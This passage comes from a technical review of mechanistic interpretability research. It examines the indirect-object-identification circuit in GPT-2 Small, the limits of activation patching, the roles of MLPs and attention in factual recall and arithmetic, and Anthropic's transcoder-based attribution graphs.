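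The completeness test is designed to catch such omissions. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit. If C contains everything that M uses for the task, then removing any set of heads K from both should leave them about equally good:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K

The gap was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search for the sets with the largest gaps found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

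The third test, minimality, checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that removing the head itself would then change the logit difference. They found such a set for every head, though for some heads the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

### The MLPs that patching leaves out

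Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention because the task requires moving information between positions, and treated the MLPs as black boxes. Removing one MLP at a time did little damage, except for the first, whose removal reversed the sign of the logit difference, so that the model preferred the wrong name. Removing all the others together had the same effect, with a logit difference of −1.1. The later MLPs are therefore necessary as a group, although the model can do without any one of them. The name movers also depend on the first MLP, since the copying test applied their value-output maps to vectors that this MLP had already processed.

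Path patching would miss much of what MLPs contribute even if one applied it to them. Suppose a component's output is c + v(x), where c is the same for both prompts and v(x) depends on the names. Patching changes the output by

(c + v(x_new)) − (c + v(x_orig)) = v(x_new) − v(x_orig)

and c drops out, even if the model can't do the task without it. Both prompts contain people's names, and in both the next word should be a recipient. If an MLP works out either fact, most of that work is in c. MLPs can also act between two heads in the circuit. Step 2 lets them recompute, so a "direct" connection from one head to another may pass through several MLPs that change the information on the way.

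Causal scrubbing is a stricter test of the same explanation. It replaces everything the explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from other prompts, separately for each path through the model. One of the circuit's discoverers later tried this on 100 sentences. With all MLPs on the circuit's paths working normally, the circuit kept about 50% of the logit difference, well below the 87% from the faithfulness test, probably in part because this kind of replacement is harsher. When only direct connections between the circuit's heads remained, the circuit kept 22%, although this version allowed more of the processing that leads into the circuit. Results varied widely between sentences, but the drop from 50% to 22% suggests that MLPs between the heads contribute substantially to the circuit's effect.

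The experiments support only the claim that heads carry most of the difference between a sentence with a repeated name and one without. The broader claim that MLPs hardly matter here is nevertheless widely repeated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), for example, quotes a GPT-5 description of the circuit in which MLPs play "a relatively minor role".

The roles of attention heads and MLPs in this task could also differ between models. After the circuit was published, an interpretability researcher suggested that a version of GPT-Neo about the size of GPT-2 Small does the task by composing MLPs. This hypothesis appeared in a list of research ideas, with no experiment to support it. GPT-Neo would also be an odd model to generalize from, since the logit lens fails on it.

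### Is the behavior routing?

The last step counts as routing by all three tests. A name mover head copies "Mary" from one position to another, its value-output map is linear, and a linear reader could already have recovered "Mary" at the original position.

Finding out which name repeats is different. Take two names and the four possible sentences, and write each as the order in which the names appear:

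- The second name repeats: Mary, John, John; and John, Mary, Mary.
- The first name repeats: Mary, John, Mary; and John, Mary, John.

In each group, each name appears exactly once in each of the three places. A linear score adds up one number per name and place, so each group has the same total over its two sentences, and the score can't put both sentences of one group above a cutoff and both of the other below it. The position of the repeated name is therefore a new feature in the strict sense, like the exclusive or in the first section. As far as Wang and colleagues could tell, attention heads compute it by comparing the current token with earlier ones in their query-key maps. On this evidence, the name-mover heads move information but the duplicate-token heads transform it, so the behavior would not be pure routing even if the MLPs did nothing.

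The task doesn't require this. A model can solve it by giving each name a point for every mention in the first clause and subtracting a point for a mention in the second, which leaves "Mary" with 1 and "John" with 0. This sum is linear, and heads with fixed attention patterns can compute it if the names always appear in the same positions.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) trains a model that works partly in this way, with one layer, two heads and no MLPs. One head mostly writes the sum of the two names and the other mostly writes the right name minus the wrong one, so the wrong name roughly cancels. The model makes no errors, while a version with a single head can only split its prediction between the two names. But the second head's attention changes with the order of the names, so this model isn't purely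 linear either. The task is also far easier than GPT-2's, with only six names and 60 possible sequences, all of which appeared in training.

### When both names repeat

Wang and colleagues describe the model's method as an algorithm: find the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. If both names occur twice, none remains. To exploit this, they repeated the correct name by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. GPT-2 Small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of the wrong name, "John", instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. The researchers had correctly predicted a weakness from the algorithm, but the model still got more than three-quarters of the sentences right even though the algorithm gives no answer for them.

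A later forum post reported an even smaller effect when the second "Mary" was only part of a place name, as in "John and Mary went to Mary Park". Over 128 pairs of sentences, replacing a neutral word such as "Cedar" with the correct name lowered the logit difference by 0.23 on average, and accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%. The duplicate-token heads did detect the repetition, putting a little over half of their attention on the first "Mary", compared with almost none in the control sentences. But the S-inhibition heads still mostly attended to the second "John". Detecting that a name repeats is therefore not enough to suppress it. Something else, which the published algorithm leaves out, must determine which repeated name the S-inhibition heads pick up.

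When both names repeat, the isolated circuit does better than the whole model. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured both:

| Mentions of the right name | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 |

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the procedure for isolating a circuit, which replaces the activity on every path outside the circuit with an average. The only path it leaves into the duplicate-token heads starts at the second "John". The heads therefore receive no signal that "Mary" also repeats, so the test itself steers them to the right answer. When the researchers searched for new circuits on these sentences, they found all the original heads again, with some added connections from the extra mentions.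 The original set of heads seems sound, but the simple account of what they do needs more work.

### An MLP direction that seems to hold the position

If the position of the repeated name is a simple two-way signal, a single direction in the model's activations might represent it. To test a direction v of length 1, researchers patch only along it. If a and b are a component's activations on two prompts, the patched activation for the second prompt is

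b + (v·a − v·b) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can make a component look important when the model doesn't use it. For example, an MLP might have two neurons. The first is 1 when one name repeats and −1 when the other does. Later layers read only the second, which is always 0. If we patch along v = (1, 1)/√2 from (1, 0) into (−1, 0), the difference along v is √2, so the patch adds (1, 1) and the result is (0, 1). The patch has used a difference in the neuron that later layers don't read to activate the one they do, which could change the answer. Patching the whole activation would change only the first neuron, so the answer would stay the same.

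Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 Small, in the layer 8 MLP at the last token. They trained the direction so that patching along it would make the model prefer the repeated name, and compared it with a direction in the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

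| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without the part that later components can't read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name, so this MLP doesn't normally carry the position. In the residual stream, patching the whole activation had a similar effect to patching the single direction, and S-inhibition heads write to that direction. Makelov and colleagues even produced the illusion in an MLP whose weights they had replaced with random numbers.

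They expect it wherever an unused MLP sits between two components that communicate through the residual stream. An MLP usually has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so it has many directions that don't affect later layers. Its neurons also receive the signal passing between the two components, so their activations correlate with it. In the same paper, GPT-2 XL showed a stronger version of the result on factual questions. A successful patch along one MLP direction is therefore poor evidence that the MLP computed the feature, unless patching the whole MLP also works.

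### Attribution without a second prompt

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, avoid the choice of a second prompt altogether. Their method relies on the fact that every vector in the residual stream is a sum. For y = z₁ + … + zₘ, it scores each part by how close it comes to the whole:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁, 0)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. Dividing by the total of all the scores gives each part's share. If y = (3, 1) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 1), the scores are 3 and 1, and the shares are 75% and 25%. The method starts from the final vector, keeps the parts whose share is above a threshold, and repeats this for each of them down to the input. It needs only one run of the model and took 5 seconds on 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search by patching.

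On the name task, most of the heads this method found belong to the known circuit. It also found several heads outside the circuit that were active on nearly every prompt. These dropped out of the results when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for three-name sentences, as one would expect if the heads do work required for both kinds of sentence.

They also showed how much the choice of second prompt can matter, using a task in which a war or journey lasts from one year to another and the model must name a later year. When the starting year in the second prompt ended in 01, the heads that make the comparison looked as important there as in the original prompt. Those heads stood out as specific to the task when the starting year ended in 00 instead. With a starting year ending in 01, the model still has to rule out a final year ending in 00, so it has a comparison to make in both prompts,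 and patching between them would hide it.

This method generally gives MLPs higher shares than attention heads. But it splits each attention layer into its heads and leaves each MLP whole, so the higher shares are weak evidence of how much of the behavior is transformation. A large share also doesn't show that the model needs the component.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, ran into this second problem with another method that needs no patching. Their method recovered each of the three kinds of connection that Wang and colleagues had named in at least 95% of traces, but it also assigned a lot of credit to first-layer components on every prompt, whether or not the prompt contained the task. When Chen and colleagues switched to sentences with no repeated name, the circuit's components in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the main contributors 30 to 70 percentage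 points less often, while first-layer components appeared there about as often as before. The first-layer components behave like the constant c in the patching equation, which patching can't detect and attribution detects without showing whether the task depends on it.

### The same heads on another task

A circuit used for only one kind of sentence would reveal little about the rest of the model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the name circuit again in GPT-2 Medium, then traced how the model does a second task. The prompt describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of one. The model has to copy the right color from the prompt, and it does so only 49.6% of the time.

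Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each step of the trace. This gave 32 heads in total across the two tasks, 25 of which were in both circuits. In the color task, duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the question mentions an object from the description, and mover heads copy a color. The circuits differ mainly between these steps. In place of the S-inhibition heads, other heads bring information about the object in question to the last token, which determines where the mover heads attend. When Merullo and colleagues stopped these other heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among the three colors. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads left accuracy at about 50%.

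The S-inhibition heads are also active on the color task, but they spread their signal over all the colors instead of singling out the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that the circuit worked as it does on the name task, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The mover heads responded as expected from the name circuit. So most of the model's errors came from attending to the wrong color, and it could already copy the right one without changes to any MLP.

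### Other models and training runs

The 2022 circuit describes one small model from 2019, and later studies have tested how much of it carries over. It has held up fairly well within GPT-2 Small. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports close agreement with the circuit, plus some differences between sentences that start with "Mary and John" and "John and Mary". In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split the heads' weight matrices into simple parts without using labels from the circuit. They found that parts of a duplicate-token head and an induction head feed one of the S-inhibition heads, as Wang and colleagues had claimed.

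The number of heads involved is less stable. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that can carry the answer. They ran the model on one prompt but replaced some heads' outputs at the last token with the same heads' outputs from a second prompt, which repeated a different name. A set was large enough if the model then switched to the second prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 Small needs three heads, and five models with the same design but different random starting weights need two each.

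This is consistent with the count of 26, because the test covers only the delivery of the answer. It uses the tested heads' outputs from a run in which the rest of the model had already identified the repeated name.

Ten training runs of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random seed all produced models with 91% to 99% accuracy, but the size of the smallest set varied. It was one head in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the tenth run, the smallest set the search found had five heads. The heads can also change during a single run. In one run, accuracy stayed at 94% or higher from step 20,000 on, while the share of prompts on which the best single head could carry the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

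The signal the heads carry seems to vary less across models. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) studied six models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. In each model, the task depended on one small set of directions at the repeated name, a quarter to halfway through the layers, and another at the last token, about three-quarters or more of the way through. The two sets together had 16 to 143 dimensions, less than 5% of the residual stream's width. Keeping only these directions preserved the behavior (an AUC above 0.99 for telling which name is right), and removing them lowered the AUC to between 0.53 and 0.69. Reversing the signal at either place made the model choose the wrong name.

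Schiffman then fitted a linear map from the repeated name to the last token. When he swapped the signal at the repeated name, the map predicted 61% to 87% of the resulting change at the last token. In all six models, most of what happens between these two positions therefore passes the linearity test for routing. But the map starts at a depth where the model has already found the repetition, so it doesn't cover the comparison needed to find it, which no linear map can make.

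## Factual recall and arithmetic, where both kinds of component are needed

In the name task, the prompt already contains the answer. But to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a model has to supply a word that isn't in the prompt, and to complete "25 + 7 =" it has to calculate a new number. Both tasks need attention and MLPs, but in roughly opposite orders. For facts, early MLPs process the subject ("Space Needle"), then attention carries the result to the end of the prompt. For sums, attention first carries the numbers to the end, where MLPs produce the answer.

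### MLPs as key-value memories

The idea that MLPs store facts owes much to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out the offsets, they write an MLP as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ·x) vᵢ

The key kᵢ determines which inputs activate neuron i, and the value vᵢ is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. (These keys and values are different from the ones in attention.) For example, a neuron might activate at the end of "Space Needle" and add a vector that raises the logit of "Seattle".

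"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied what activates feed-forward neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. It sampled 10 neurons from each layer and collected the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most. Graduate students who read the passages found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons. In the lower layers, these were mostly surface patterns, such as text ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, more of the patterns were topics, such as television shows.

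The evidence about values is weaker. Geva, Schuster and colleagues used the unembedding to find the token that each neuron's value promotes most, and compared it with the next word in the passage that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and matched for at most about 3.5% of neurons in later layers. That rate is far above chance (0.0004%), but it leaves most neurons unexplained. A layer's output also usually combines many neurons. A typical passage activated 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it.

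Researchers still use the key-value view. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares MLP neurons with the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into simpler parts. But being able to interpret a neuron doesn't show that the model uses it to recall a fact.

### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for causal evidence with a form of patching called causal tracing. It takes three runs:

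1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually makes it lose the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore a saved activation at one position and layer.

The restored activation's effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second.

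In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP updates over a range of neighboring layers recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention updates recovered up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

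Meng and colleagues then restored the residual stream at the subject's last token while holding the MLPs there at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring higher layers still worked. Holding attention at its noisy values instead did not have the same effect. The model therefore needs the middle MLPs to process the subject's name before it can give the answer.

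Like path patching, causal tracing misses work that a component does identically in both runs. The noise affects only the subject, so tracing reveals little about how the model processes the relation ("is in downtown"). *Beyond Importance* (2026) swapped activations between prompts in GPT-2 Small and found that the first MLP responds strongly to the relation at the last token, while attention in layer 9 responds mainly to the subject. Its method ranked that MLP first among 24 components for factual recall, but zero ablation ranked it ninth.

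### From subject to attribute in three steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced factual recall through to the model's output, using about 1,200 facts each in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. In their account, early MLPs first add many of the subject's attributes at the subject's last position. Information about the relation then reaches the last position of the prompt, where attention heads extract the attribute that the relation calls for.

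To measure enrichment, they applied the logit lens at the subject's last token and calculated what share of the top 50 tokens appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. The share approached 50% in the upper layers of both models, while the average of the subject's token embeddings gave 4% in GPT-2 XL. Zeroing the MLP updates in ten consecutive early layers cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

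This measures loose association more than accurate recall. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

Geva, Bastings and colleagues stopped the last position in the prompt from attending to chosen tokens over several neighboring layers, to find out at which layers information reaches it. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45% at earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to arrive before information about the subject.

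They then used the unembedding to decode each update at the last position. For 68.2% of the facts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention update had the model's answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. The extraction rate fell by up to half when attention received the subject's vectors from early layers instead of the enriched ones.

### Movers that hold part of the knowledge

These heads select the attribute from many others, convert it into a form that the unembedding can read, or both. The logit lens ranked the attribute about 1,000th on average at the subject's position, but first in the attention update. If the heads only copied what the MLPs had already retrieved, the attribute should have ranked high at the subject's position too.

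Some of the conversion is visible in the heads' weights. Geva, Bastings and colleagues combined each head's value-output map with the token embeddings, much as Elhelo and Geva later did to find heads for capitals. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the attribute was among the top ten tokens in at least one head's map for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, these subject-attribute pairs were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and some heads held hundreds of them.

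Like the capital heads, these heads both move information and store facts, because the matrix that carries the information also links subjects to attributes. These percentages don't measure how often the model relies on that link, because the analysis used raw token embeddings, while the heads receive enriched vectors, which may already contain the attribute in another form.

A transformer can select the attribute with either an MLP or attention. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves this for two designs. One averages the tokens with uniform attention and uses an MLP to select the attribute. The other has no MLP and uses one attention head for each relation, so the selection happens in the attention patterns.

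### Adding up partial answers

The three-step account suggests that the last position asks for one attribute and receives it. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found a less tidy process in Pythia-2.8B. They gave the model prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and split each head's direct logit attribution by the position it read from. With the normalization scale s fixed, position j contributes

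Aₕ(i, j) uₜ·Wₕxⱼ / s

to the logit of token t through head h. Some heads drew mostly on the subject and promoted its attributes, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others drew mostly on the relation and promoted countries in general. Mixed heads did both, and MLPs also promoted many answers that fit the relation.

With made-up numbers, the contributions might add up like this:

| Source | "Italy" | "Rome" | "Spain" |
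|---|---|---|---|
| Heads reading the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Heads and MLPs using the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The two rows pick out "Italy" only when added together. Choosing the largest logit works like the cutoff in the toy model, which turned a sum into an AND.

Subject heads often promote attributes that are irrelevant to the relation in the prompt. For example, one promoted "basketball" on "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Patching the top relation heads didn't reduce performance on average, which suggests that their output hardly depends on the subject. Chughtai and colleagues saw signs that it depends more on the subject in larger models.

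### Where tracing finds a fact and where editing works

Meng and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing a single MLP, with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Let W be the MLP's second matrix, k the neuron activations at the subject's last token, and v an output that would make the model give the new answer. ROME replaces W with

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

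Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which activations are common, and using it limits how much the edit disturbs other memories. On a test of 10,000 facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

A successful edit at a layer doesn't show that the model had stored the fact there. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6% on the same measure, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing doesn't predict where an edit will work. The paper compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there, for 652 facts in GPT-J. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits, the correlation was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

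Average success for these edits was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Editing therefore works even at layers where tracing detects little of the fact. This is probably because a new vector only has to enter the subject's position early enough for some later attention layer to carry it onward. Successful editing thus shows that a layer can override a fact, but not that the model normally retrieves the fact there.

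When Hase and colleagues made the editing task more like tracing, by adding noise to the subject and using the true answer as the target, tracing results were related to editing success. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success much better.

### What later studies changed

Newer models don't seem to look up a fact in a single place. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied 2,000 facts in each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They froze the subject's vectors from a given layer onward and looked for the earliest starting layer that still let the model answer correctly. On average, this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

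Hochman and colleagues then searched for a minimal set of layers that could process the subject, giving the remaining layers activations from a different subject. Most facts needed several layers, and some layers could be skipped. In over 80% of cases in both models, a search that could use deeper layers found a second set that also worked. They propose that this explains the editing result, since an edit can succeed at any stage the computation has to pass through. They don't know whether the models use the second set in normal operation.

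Their results also make enrichment and extraction harder to separate. In Llama, half of the main sets needed at least one layer to pass information about the subject to later tokens before the subject's own processing was finished. However, each of their layers includes both attention and an MLP, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of attention and MLPs separately in 17 models. In most GPT and Llama models, early MLPs had the larger effect, as in the older studies. In most Qwen-based models, restoring early attention also had a large effect, and zeroing it did substantial damage. Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store many of their facts in attention.

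In their other test, however, MLPs mattered more. They restored the subject's vector and then held one kind of component at its noisy values, as Meng and colleagues had done. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, holding attention at its noisy values reduced the benefit of restoration by 8%, while doing the same to MLPs reduced it by 84%. Choe and colleagues suspect that information got around the blocked attention by other paths. Another possibility is that early attention gathers the pieces of the subject's name and MLPs then look up its attributes. The restored vector would already include the gathered name, so blocking attention afterward would do little.

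*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a similar division of labor in a language model that fills in masked tokens. The effect was 0.238 when the first layer's attention was restored, 0.781 when the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 were restored, and 0.943 when both were restored. No single MLP layer had an effect above about 0.03, so the eight layers together had a far larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

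An MLP that can recall facts also needs the right input at the right depth. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) compared language models with LLaVA models, which add image input to the same kind of language model. To recall facts, the language models used early layers at the subject's tokens and later layers at the last token. When the subject came from an image, the LLaVA models used only the later layers at the last token, even though they still had the early MLPs.

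### Following a sum

For arithmetic, most of the evidence comes from patching. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, asked GPT-J questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" and replaced one component's output with its output for other numbers. The results suggest these stages:

1. The first MLP processes "25" and "7" at their own positions.
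2. Attention in layers 11 to 18 brings information about both numbers, and about the operation, to the last position.
3. MLPs around layers 19 and 20 at the last position add information about the result, 32.

To separate the numbers from the result, Stolfo and colleagues compared questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping a component's output between these questions should still have an effect if the output carries the numbers, but hardly any if it carries only the result. Attention had much the same pattern of effects as before. The MLPs at the last position in the second half of the model accounted for only 4.4% of the total effect of all MLPs, down from 40.2%. Three other models showed similar drops.

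Addition doesn't strictly require an MLP. Suppose a model stored each number on a single scale and attention added 25 and 7 at the last position to give s = 32. If each candidate token t had the logit 2ts − t², then "32" would score 1,024 and both "31" and "33" would score 1,023. Each token's logit is linear in s, so the whole addition would pass the linearity test. Whether addition is a transformation therefore depends on how the model represents numbers.

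Probes give some evidence about whether MLPs compute the answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, trained linear probes to read the answer from Llama 3 8B and succeeded only at the last position, from layer 16 onward. This alone doesn't show that MLPs compute the answer, because the numbers may not have reached that position earlier. *Assign and Add* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison in a small model trained on modular addition. Attention had already brought both numbers to the final position before the last MLP, but probes could predict the model's answer only after that MLP.

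Moving the numbers to the last position isn't enough either. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that they get there in GPT-2 XL too, but the model struggles to produce the right result.

### Many rough rules instead of one algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues examined neurons in the MLPs that compute the result. About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, or 1.5% of the layer's total, were enough for Llama 3 8B to do basic arithmetic. Many follow simple rules. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. An automated method matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule, though it counted a 60% overlap as a match.

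Rules like these can add up to an exact answer. For 25 + 7, one neuron might add 1 to the logit of every number from 30 to 39, and another might add 1 to the logit of every number ending in 2. Only 32 gets both increases. The sum 14 + 18 would activate the same two neurons, so swapping their outputs between the two questions would change nothing.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes another arrangement in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, where separate groups of MLP neurons handle different digits of the answer. As in GPT-J, particular attention layers move the operands to the last position.

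The transfer can take as few as two layers. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B on sums of three numbers. For the first 15 layers, they replaced each position's vector with its average over prompts that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. They then let the last position read from the others in only two layers. After that, it could attend only to itself and the token that marks the start of the text. The restricted model still correctly answered 99.5% of the sums that the full model gets right, so the model doesn't need to add the first two numbers at an earlier position and pass their total along.

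The same restrictions worked less well on other operations. Of the problems that the full model gets right, the restricted model solved 71% for multiplication and 31% for the form A − B + C. With Llama 3.1 8B, it solved 50% for multiplication but 97% for A − B + C. So a brief transfer followed by computation at the last position is enough for some calculations, but even closely related models differ in which ones.

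### The balance changes with the task, position and layer

Stolfo and colleagues ran their patching experiment on two other tasks in GPT-J. One asked for a number stated in the prompt, which might say how many of each of two things Paul has. The other asked for facts. The table shows the share of the total MLP effect that came from MLPs in the second half of the model at the last position.

| Task | Share from late MLPs at the last position |
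|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 40.2% |
| Finding a number in the prompt | 8.7% |
| Factual recall | 4.2% |

MLPs may matter just as much for facts despite the low share, since their main effect came from early layers at the subject's tokens, where causal tracing also finds it. Recall would therefore look mostly like routing if measured only at the last position, and mostly like transformation if measured at the subject's position. The shares also compare MLPs only with one another, so they don't measure how much attention contributes to any task.

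Even within a single layer, the tasks depend on different parts of the MLP. Stolfo and colleagues ranked the 4,096 output dimensions of the layer 19 MLP by their effect on each task. The top 400 dimensions for sums written in digits overlapped by 50% with the top 400 for sums written in words. The overlap between arithmetic and factual recall was 9% to 10%, about what would be expected by chance.

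*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri et al., 2025) reports a similar separation between recall and reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B. Disabling the components linked to recall lowered recall accuracy by 15 percentage points and reasoning accuracy by 2. Disabling those linked to reasoning lowered recall accuracy by 3 points and reasoning accuracy by 14. But the study used only 30 prompts of each kind, so a 15-point drop amounts to four or five answers.

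## Tracing features while attention patterns are held fixed

Most of the experiments on facts and sums patched whole layers, which helps locate a computation but reveals little about its steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), from Anthropic, introduced a method that traces a model's computation on a single prompt in much smaller steps. The method replaces the MLPs with units that people can often interpret, copies the attention patterns from the original run, and calculates how much each unit contributes to later ones. This gives a detailed account of what MLPs compute and what heads carry. But because the attention patterns are copied, the method doesn't explain why each head attended where it did, so it leaves out any transformation involved in choosing a position.

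### A readable substitute for the MLPs

Anthropic (2023) argued against using neurons as the units to trace because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image model, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

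A transcoder is meant to undo this. It is a separate network that imitates an MLP with many more units, called features, and a training penalty keeps most of them at zero. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to trace circuits in 2024. Ameisen and colleagues extended the idea to a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP updates of that layer and all later ones:

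aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = Σₖ Dₖₗaₖ, with k ≤ l

Here xₗ is the residual stream input to the MLP in layer l, aₗ lists the activations of that layer's features, and ŷₗ approximates the MLP's update. Eₗ and Dₖₗ are trained matrices. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Its normalized reconstruction error is 21.7%, which is roughly the share of the MLPs' output that it fails to reproduce. For an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues achieved an error of 11.5% with 10 million features, of which about 88 are active per token.

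When the transcoder replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the model's top next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, a substitute that often gives a different answer is a poor basis for explaining the original, so the tracing method corrects the substitute's errors separately for each prompt.

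### From the substitute to a graph

For a given prompt, the method takes these steps:

1. Run the original model and save its attention patterns, its normalization scales and its MLP updates.
2. Run the transcoder on the same activations, and record which features are active and how far each imitated update is from the real one.
3. Add the missing part back as an error term, and keep the attention patterns and normalization scales fixed at their saved values.
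4. Calculate the direct effect of every active feature, token embedding and error term on later features and on the output logits.
5. Remove the nodes and connections that contribute least to the output.

The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original because the error terms correct whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The outputs would match even if the transcoder had learned nothing, so the match is no evidence that the features are right.

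With the patterns and scales fixed, the only nonlinearity left is each feature's threshold. The input to feature t, before the threshold, is therefore a sum:

hₜ = Σₛ aₛwₛₜ

Each term is one connection in the attribution graph. The weight wₛₜ is the sum over all linear paths from s to t, whether along the residual stream or through the value-output maps of attention heads.

In the toy model from the first section, when both features are present, the neuron at B receives 0.9 from position A, 1.1 from position B and an offset of −1, for a total of 1.0. A graph of this kind would correctly show that A's feature mattered and that the head carried it. But the 0.9 is the head's attention weight, which the graph treats as a constant. If the head had attended to A only because of something else in the prompt, the graph would not show that cause.

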